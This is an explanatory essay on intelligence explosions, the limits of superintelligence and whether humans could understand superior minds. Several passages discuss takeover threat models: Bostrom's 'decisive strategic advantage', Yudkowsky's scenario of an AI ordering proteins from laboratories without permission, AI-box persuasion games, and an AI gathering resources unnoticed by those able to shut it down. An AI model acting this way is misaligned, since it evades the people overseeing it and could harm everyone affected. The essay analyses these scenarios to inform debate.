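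Some software improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training power multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training power. With training power at 100, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further has no effect until someone builds more computers.

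An intelligence explosion could start despite a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that acceleration would last only until computing power ran short. How far progress would get before then depends on *σ*, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. Epoch knew of no good estimate of *σ*, but Whitfill and Wu have since produced two incompatible ones.

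More capable AI also earns money, which can buy more computers. Davidson and colleagues (2026) studied networks of such feedback loops and found that loops can sustain acceleration together even when each is too weak to do so alone. In a simple version of the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the loops' strengths must add up to more than 1 to sustain acceleration. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 and two loops through the economy with strengths of 0.2 each would total 1.1. The loops through the economy are slower, however, because they require building factories and data centres.

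### Steps and generation times

In the equations so far, improvement is continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a new model cannot help with research until its training is finished. Ord shows that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

If efficiency starts at 1 and grows continuously at a yearly rate equal to its square, it becomes infinite after one year. If the gains instead arrive only at the end of each year, when efficiency rises by the square of its current value, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. This growth is very fast, but efficiency remains finite at every date, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps fit into any finite period. The same is true of any process whose generation time has a minimum, however short.

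Ord's theorem states when a true mathematical singularity occurs. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th generation, efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in efficiency add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first of these the *Zeno condition*, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Generations of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, each half as long as the last, satisfy it because they total 24 months. Efficiency then passes every finite level within two years, even if it rises by only 1 in each generation. Generations of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, where the *n*th takes 12/*n* months, also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite.

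Two extreme examples show how little the size of the gains matters to the theorem. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies efficiency *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and raises efficiency by just 1/*n*. Only the second process has a singularity.

Yet the first process grows far faster at first. Starting from 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in its fourth generation, after 25 months. By then the second has reached about 3, and its singularity is still almost a century away. Whether an intelligence explosion has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI would become powerful.

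The theorem also shows that accelerating growth need not reach infinity at a finite date, although people often infer that it will. If AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity at a finite date. Measured doubling times can mislead in the same way, because they can shrink towards zero when each generation brings a larger gain, even if every generation takes equally long.

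Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out soon. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving a model after its main training. Ord would therefore normally expect an explosion to produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

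He describes a plausible course with four phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI approaches some limit and levels off.

Suppose every generation doubles efficiency, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The second phase lasts about nine years. Efficiency then rises 4,096-fold every year until the last phase begins. Without the minimum, efficiency would become infinite after exactly ten years.

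### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's published figures on its own work. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share at over 90% for September. The company also estimates that AI, with only high-level human supervision, carried out 1% of its research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. For this estimate, it divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each.

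The second figure is more informative, because an engineer who no longer types code may still decide what the code should do. But Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the separate ratings, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of research humans still do. Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at research decisions. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

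None of these figures shows whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work that out using Epoch AI's capabilities index. They assumed that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which gives returns of 1, and calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

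For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Staff surveyed by Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If they were right, and if the earlier model had not helped at all, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required those 16 points to make research more than nine times as productive. The loop was therefore probably not self-sustaining over that period, especially since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains.

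They also think that the gain per point is rising, so the average over the period may understate the current value. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If companies are putting in far more effort than the calculation assumes, the returns are lower than estimated.

Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up progress only briefly before the parts of model training that AI could not improve became a bottleneck. The acceleration might also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. In Chalmers's terms, the ability to improve software would then explode, but many of the abilities people care about would not.

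In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, more than bigger training runs, had driven the recent growth in AI's capabilities. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power went into training Claude. If so, they may also have underestimated how quickly its software improved, which would raise the estimated returns. But Kaplan also described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the view that experiments could become a bottleneck.

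Informed people still disagree widely about the pace. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Ege Erdil took the slower view, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In May of that year, Jack Clark of Anthropic had given a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because an AI system could build its successor without accelerating progress.

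### Why measurements cannot settle the question

Suppose companies published everything, and the next five generations of AI took 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. Efficiency could reach infinity within two years of the start if the times kept halving, but not if they never fell below a week. The five measurements fit both futures, because the Zeno condition depends on the whole infinite series. Ord makes the same point about returns. Returns above 1 today are some evidence for an explosion, but they could later fall below 1, and returns below 1 today could later rise.

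The model's sensitivity to small differences in returns makes this worse. If *λ* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the last when returns are 1.07, and about 5% more when they are 0.93. The two paths would be hard to tell apart for several generations, and the published ranges for returns are far wider than the gap between these two values.

Measurements can still help with nearer-term questions, such as whether progress is accelerating now and which step of research is slowing it. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling while AI was doing a growing share of the research, that would suggest the growth rate was approaching a limit, though possibly a very high one.

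## How much could a more intelligent mind achieve?

AI self-improvement, however fast, matters only if extra intelligence lets a mind do more. Computational irreducibility may limit what such a mind can do, but nobody has proved how often that limit applies. For chaotic systems and exhaustive searches, we can calculate fairly precisely what a better mind would gain.

### Forecasting chaotic systems

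In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *δ*, grows at rate *λ* and ruins the forecast when it reaches size *Δ*, the forecast lasts for

*T* = ln(*Δ*/*δ*) / *λ*

Because *δ* appears only inside the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the Earth's predicted position grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres in ten million years, and 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in a hundred million. Measuring to within 15 micrometres, a million times more precisely, would extend the forecast by 60 million years. Another millionfold improvement would require measuring to less than the width of an atom, and would add only 60 million more.

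Weather may be even harder to predict. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that small eddies spoil forecasts faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems half the size of the largest to the largest themselves, and each halving of size cuts this time to 63%, the ratio that the standard theory of turbulence implies. The times 5, 3.1, 2.0, 1.3 and so on would add up to 13.5 days, and no measurement could make a detailed forecast last longer. Meteorologists usually put the real limit at about two weeks, and the best forecasts are already useful for about ten days.

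A superintelligence would therefore gain little by trying to predict the weather on a particular day next year. It might gain more by acting, because a small push can have a large effect in a chaotic system. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send a spacecraft with little fuel to a comet it had not been built to visit.

### Searches that double

Suppose a problem involves *n* yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the right combination is to try them all. Each added choice doubles the work. A millionfold speed-up equals about 20 doublings, so a computer that could handle 50 choices can now handle about 70 in the same time. The table compares this problem with others whose difficulty grows more slowly.

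| Work needed for size *n* | Largest size before | Largest size after a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 50 | 50,000,000 |
| *n*² | 50 | 50,000 |
| *n*³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2^(*n*/2) | 50 | 90 |
| 2^*n* | 50 | 70 |

Intelligence can help more than speed here, because a more intelligent mind may find a method that moves a problem up the table. In the subset sum problem, we have *n* numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to a given total. With 100 numbers there are about 10³⁰ subsets. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni split the numbers into two halves, listed the possible sums of each half and looked for a matching pair. This takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ sums, more than 500 trillion times fewer. The next improvement was much smaller. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a method that takes about 2^(0.49*n*) steps instead of 2^(0.5*n*), which halves the work for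 100 numbers.

Some searches that seemed to require exponentially growing work do not. In 3-SAT, the task is to set *n* true-or-false variables so that they meet a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. According to the *exponential time hypothesis*, the work must grow exponentially with *n* in the worst case. Computer scientists had derived many other limits from this hypothesis, but AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input.

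The difference could in principle be huge. If the work grew as 2^√*n*, a millionfold speed-up would raise the largest solvable problem from 3,600 variables to about 6,400, instead of adding only 20 variables. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So the conjectured limit was false, but the algorithm that refutes it solves no practical problem any faster.

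### The physical limits of computation

Physics also limits how much any machine can compute. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases roughly a thousand bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times Landauer's minimum. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid even that minimum by running without erasing anything.

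The physical limits on computing speed are much further away. Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Reaching that limit would mean turning the computer's whole mass into energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so anyone is unlikely to build one. An H100 card, a present-day AI processor that weighs about a kilogram, is some 35 orders of magnitude slower than Lloyd's limit.

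This leaves a lot of room for growth. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI doesn't level off until it is many orders of magnitude above its starting point, hyperbolic growth could describe most of the rise, even if that growth is brief.

Yet that extra speed would barely help with an exhaustive search. Going from an H100 to Lloyd's limit would let the search cover only about 119 more yes-or-no choices in the same time. Lloyd later estimated that the whole observable universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, too few to try every combination of 400 such choices. Even a superior mind would therefore have to avoid searches that large.

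### A limit that AI found and then proved

The Fourier transform turns a signal, such as a sound recording, into a list of the frequencies in it. For *N* samples, the obvious method takes about *N*² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *N* log *N*. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion, or 50,000 times fewer.

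For decades nobody found a method that beat *N* log *N* by more than a constant factor. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published one that an AI model had found. The gain was so small that Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, said it beat the old method only "in some VERY theoretical sense". On 24 November, OpenAI published a much better method, with a proof that hardly any further improvement is possible. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum is about *N*√(log *N*), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. The proof is written in Lean, and within a day a blogger had rebuilt and rechecked it.

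The proof covers *linear circuits*, in which each step multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. It shows that a circuit with too few steps could be rewritten as the sum of two simple matrices, one with much repeated structure and the other mostly zeros. The Fourier transform cannot be written this way. Nobody had previously proved, without restricting which circuits were allowed, that the number of steps must grow faster than *N* for any explicit transformation of this kind.

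The possible reduction is a factor of about √(log *N*). This is 4.5 for a million samples and 16 for a signal with one sample for every atom in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Maier adds that the model ignores the time spent moving data around in memory, which is most of the running time on real computers, so engineers will keep using the old method. A superintelligence using linear circuits could not beat the limit.

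AI also overturned expert beliefs about other limits. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that *n* log *n* was "widely believed to be optimal" for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers. OpenAI's model found a slightly faster method. Experts were too optimistic, however, about multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the work could grow almost as slowly as *n*². OpenAI has now proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Expert beliefs about what is impossible are therefore a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. A proof is a much better guide, but only for the problem and model of computation it covers.

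### Useful problems are seldom the hardest ones

A mind can sometimes get around a proved limit by changing the problem. Most recordings and images contain only a few important frequencies. In 2012 researchers at MIT published a method that finds *k* frequencies among *N* in about *k* log *N* steps, if the signal contains no others. For 100 frequencies among a million, that is roughly 2,000 steps instead of 20 million, before constant factors. The method doesn't contradict the new proof, which concerns circuits that must work for every possible signal.

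Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect a superintelligence to benefit from the structure of useful problems, which are seldom worst cases. Protein folding supports this view. In simplified models, finding the most stable shape of an arbitrary chain is at least as hard as 3-SAT. But natural proteins usually fold within seconds, because evolution kept the ones that fold reliably. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many of their shapes with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

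In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solves this problem, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and gets someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a simple molecular machine that can build better ones. Some laboratories already advertised delivery within 72 hours, so the AI would not need to wait for factories. AlphaFold has since made it much easier to predict a protein's shape, but predicting what a mixture of new proteins will do is much harder, and nobody has shown that the later steps would work.

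Yudkowsky also thinks people learn far less from evidence than they could. In a 2008 essay he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. It could not confirm that hypothesis, however, because Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record. A more intelligent mind can reach the right hypothesis sooner, but it may still need a better instrument to choose between hypotheses.

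A mind can also prevail without perfect answers. Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He argues that a large enough lead could give one project a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to take control of the world.

Small advantages can add up to a decisive one. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each round, it has a 63% chance of winning most of 11 rounds and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,000. This assumes the rounds are independent and the loser never adapts. The model fits stock trading better than wars or elections, where a side gets few attempts and its opponent learns from each one.

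Persuasion is harder to assess. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade people, using only text, to let it out. He succeeded in three of five games, but he kept the conversations secret, and five games between people are weak evidence about machines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The chaos calculation gives their view of forecasting some support if politics is similarly sensitive to small events. It does not apply to persuasion, because a speaker can watch the listener's reactions and try again.

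### A drug that people have to take for a year

Developing a drug still takes a long time even when AI speeds up the thinking. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. One AI system identified the protein that the drug blocks, and another designed the molecule. In September 2026, its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced that the first patient had taken the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval.

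Insilico Medicine said in a July 2026 statement that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to find a molecule worth developing, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico chose its target protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly eleven years later. If finding the molecule had taken no time instead of 18 months, the whole process would have been only about 14% shorter.

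Thinking harder cannot replace the trial at present, because nobody knows enough about the human body to calculate what a new molecule will do in it. In an earlier trial, patients who took the highest daily dose all at once could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results were encouraging, but the trial divided only 71 patients among four groups, so chance could have played a large part. The new trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks.

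Part of the delay comes from recruiting patients. Insilico expects to enrol its last patient in November 2028, 26 months after the first, and to have results in December 2029. It plans to use about 50 hospitals and other sites, which works out at one new patient per site every four months. A better organiser with more money might recruit from ten times as many sites and save up to two years. The 52 weeks of treatment are harder to shorten, because the trial has to show whether the benefit lasts. A superintelligence might find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicted the outcome, but it would need patient data to show this.

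### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect delays like this throughout society. They think AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They disagree with technological determinists, among whom they count many heads of AI companies, who believe superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They also disagree with people at the other extreme, who treat existing rules and professions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

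Kapoor and colleagues give clinical trials as one example. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and a defender of existing institutions answers that trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think this answer is correct but would treat it as the start of the discussion, because people can change how they test drugs. They suggest asking what prevents researchers from running more tests in computer simulations.

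The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much institutions can speed up. In 2020 Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. It enrolled 30,000 volunteers in its main trial in three months, and US regulators authorised the vaccine before the end of the year. Healthy volunteers are much easier to find than people with a rare lung disease, and vaccine trials give results sooner when an infection is spreading quickly. Still, much of the usual delay evidently came from limited money and other priorities, which a superintelligence could influence by ordinary means such as lobbying or investment.

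Bostrom and Yudkowsky would reply that a superior agent might not wait for institutions. The AI in Yudkowsky's protein scenario, unlike a company that wants to sell a drug, acts without asking anyone's permission. This reply requires only that the agent act faster than the institutions that might stop it and need little from them. That is a much weaker assumption than the view Kapoor and colleagues attribute to the determinists, that superintelligence is all-powerful.

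The reply is more convincing about harm than about benefits. A cure is of little use until doctors and patients have reason to trust it, but someone can release a dangerous virus without a safety trial. Regulators may therefore delay the benefits of superintelligence without doing much to delay an attack. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient rather than rely only on making AI systems safe.

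An agent that ignored the rules would also give up much of what institutions provide. It would need electricity, laboratories and probably human helpers, and it would have to obtain them without alerting anyone able to cut it off. It would also face the same physical delays as everyone else, such as waiting for bacteria to grow and parcels to arrive. An AI that first spent years earning money and trust within the rules would find all this easier, and those years might look just like the gradual change that Kapoor and colleagues expect.

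## Could humans understand minds far beyond their own?

People can prepare for a superior mind only as far as they can foresee what it will do. Vinge thought they could foresee very little. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he called the arrival of such a mind a point where "our models must be discarded". He argued that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests changes in the real world, while people can test plans in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would, in his view, be as far ahead of us as we are of animals.

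In a discussion on the Extropians email list (1998), Vinge made a weaker claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Another member, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to someone who became superhuman. But he expected the change to be as large as the one from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, to a human, and he doubted that the result would still be the same person.

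Earlier in the same discussion, Hal Finney had pointed out that even insects predict some human behaviour. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it flies away from large animals, including people trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches live off us successfully. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. This is only mildly reassuring, because lice had a very long time to adapt to people. The dodo, which had no fear of humans, died out within about a century of meeting them.

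### Predicting the move and predicting the winner

Chess illustrates a limit on how well people can predict a superior mind's actions. If Anna could predict a champion's move in every position, she could play those moves herself and would play as well as the champion. So if she is a weaker player, some of her predictions must be wrong.

Anna's predictions won't necessarily fail often, since many moves are forced or obvious. But even if she gets each move right 95% of the time, she has only a 13% chance of predicting all 40 moves of a game, and the moves she misses may well decide the game.

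Anna can still predict that the champion will win. If the champion's Elo rating is 800 points above the opponent's, the odds are 100 to 1 in the champion's favor. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2008 essay, using Kasparov as his example. The champion finds better moves than Anna can, which is why she cannot foresee them and also why she can be confident of the result.

Confidence that a champion will win depends on knowing that the champion wants to win and has beaten strong players before. Nobody would have a comparable record for the first superintelligence, and people might be wrong about its goals. Bostrom thinks some predictions would still be possible, because money, energy and continued existence are useful for almost any goal.

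Anyone with a copy of a chess program can usually predict its next move by running the copy, even without understanding the move. Predicting a superintelligence this way would require a second copy that people could run safely.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be permanently beyond human understanding. The review *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his view that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". In a remark quoted on the blog Psybertron, he says that believing in beings "that are to us as we are to animals" means believing in the supernatural.

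In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A superior mind's hardware could therefore be better only in speed and memory, and people could add both to their own brains with the same technology. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some aliens have concepts no human brain could form, just as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answers that if such a concept required a special brain region, that region would itself be a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device could supply the same signals to a human.

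The other half of the argument is about how minds create knowledge. Deutsch (2019) follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people reach explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch infers that all thinking beings must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, and that human concepts such as creativity, disobedience and morality therefore apply to them all.

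Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy test and may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, such differences come from ideas and interests that people could in principle change. Patel then cited identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores are very similar, and Deutsch suggested that some unknown similarity in how adults treat them might be responsible. That reply is weak, but Deutsch's main claim doesn't depend on it. He could accept that people are born with different speeds and memories and still hold that the slower ones would eventually understand the same things.

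However, a person can run a program without understanding it. With pencil and paper, someone could in principle carry out every step of an alien mind's thinking and, like the person in Searle's Chinese room, understand none of it. Deutsch's brain devices might avoid this problem by becoming part of the person's own thinking. But then he has shown only that humans could become beings who understand superior minds, and people who stayed as they are might still be unable to understand them.

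### Cognitive closure

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans can never grasp some truths, however long they think. A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. For example, monkeys are cognitively closed to electrons, even though electrons exist.

McGinn thought that humans cannot understand whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We are aware of our experiences through introspection, but not of our brains, and we never find experiences when we observe a brain. He argued that theories built to explain those observations would not bring in experience either. A mind built differently might find the answer simple.

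Deutsch would say that monkeys don't create explanations, so their limits are not evidence about beings that do. Daniel Dennett added that monkeys are not puzzled by electrons, whereas people can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. McGinn's view of theories also seems too restrictive, since physicists have used mathematics to describe curved spacetime and quantum states, which are unlike anything people perceive.

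These replies weaken the case for closure without ruling it out. A reader commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* pointed out that humans could not check whether a particular idea was beyond them, because they would have to think of it first. An unsolved problem is also poor evidence for closure, because it may just be hard. Better evidence would come from a superior mind that solved the problem of consciousness, demonstrated this in a way people could check, and then failed every time it tried to teach them the solution.

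### Understanding that takes too long

Deutsch concedes that people die before they can have every possible conversation, and that some computations would outlast the universe. Another comment on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that these limits effectively restrict which theories a mind can hold.

Mathematical logic supports this objection. In any standard formal system that includes arithmetic, no computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of the theorem. If one did, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement. Some theorems that are short enough to read therefore have no proof in the system that anyone could read in a lifetime. Adding new axioms can shorten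 some of these proofs, but the larger system has the same problem.

A difference in speed alone could leave people far behind. A mind that thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Even if people could understand all its ideas, they would have time to learn only a tiny fraction of them, so they would depend on how well it could summarise and teach.

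### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

One experiment has tested whether people can learn ideas from a superhuman system. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the system had still developed many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

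"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" treats a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that AlphaZero uses to represent positions. The method compares a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searches for a simple direction on which the preferred line scored higher.

They then filtered the candidates twice. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

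Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
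| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas clever and others "not natural".

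The results suggest that people can learn some superhuman ideas from examples, but the evidence is thin. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls imply one of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, though still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

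The study also had no control group, so the players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so their results cannot show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people. Many of the discarded candidates may have been useless rather than too difficult.

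In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another chess network encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%, although those layers produced its stronger play. This is some evidence that the network used ideas less familiar to people, which fits Wolfram's suggestion that larger minds would have more concepts than ours, but people may still be able to learn such concepts.

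### Checking a proof without understanding it

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can be sure a result is right without understanding why. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026, and *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that it also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. The next day, two organisations that support the proof-checking program Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines, because Lean checks that every step follows from the rules. People need only make sure that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis and that Lean works.

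*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but the Lean code still settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can now rely on the many earlier results that assumed the hypothesis, even without knowing why it holds.

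Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written proof is about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Reading a page an hour for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 30 years to finish it. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. Another mathematician, who had worked on the problem for over a decade, has released his own proof of less than 1,000 pages, which may or may not be correct. Someone could read it in about six months at the same pace.

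Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the AI proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares it to Deep Blue's deep searches. If so, the proof is hard to understand because of its length, which fits Deutsch's view that superior minds differ only in speed and memory. But Claude learned mathematics largely from human writing, so the proof is weak evidence of what a mind with a different background might produce.

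Humans can also come to understand a proof after a machine has found it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that experts had made sense of an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts may not always manage this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, and fifty years later nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand.

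In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that proofs could arrive faster than people can process them. He wants his profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof".

### Judging and planning around superior minds

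If Deutsch is right, superintelligent machines would be people, and we could reason with them as we do with one another. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that trying to shackle such a machine's thinking would be slavery.

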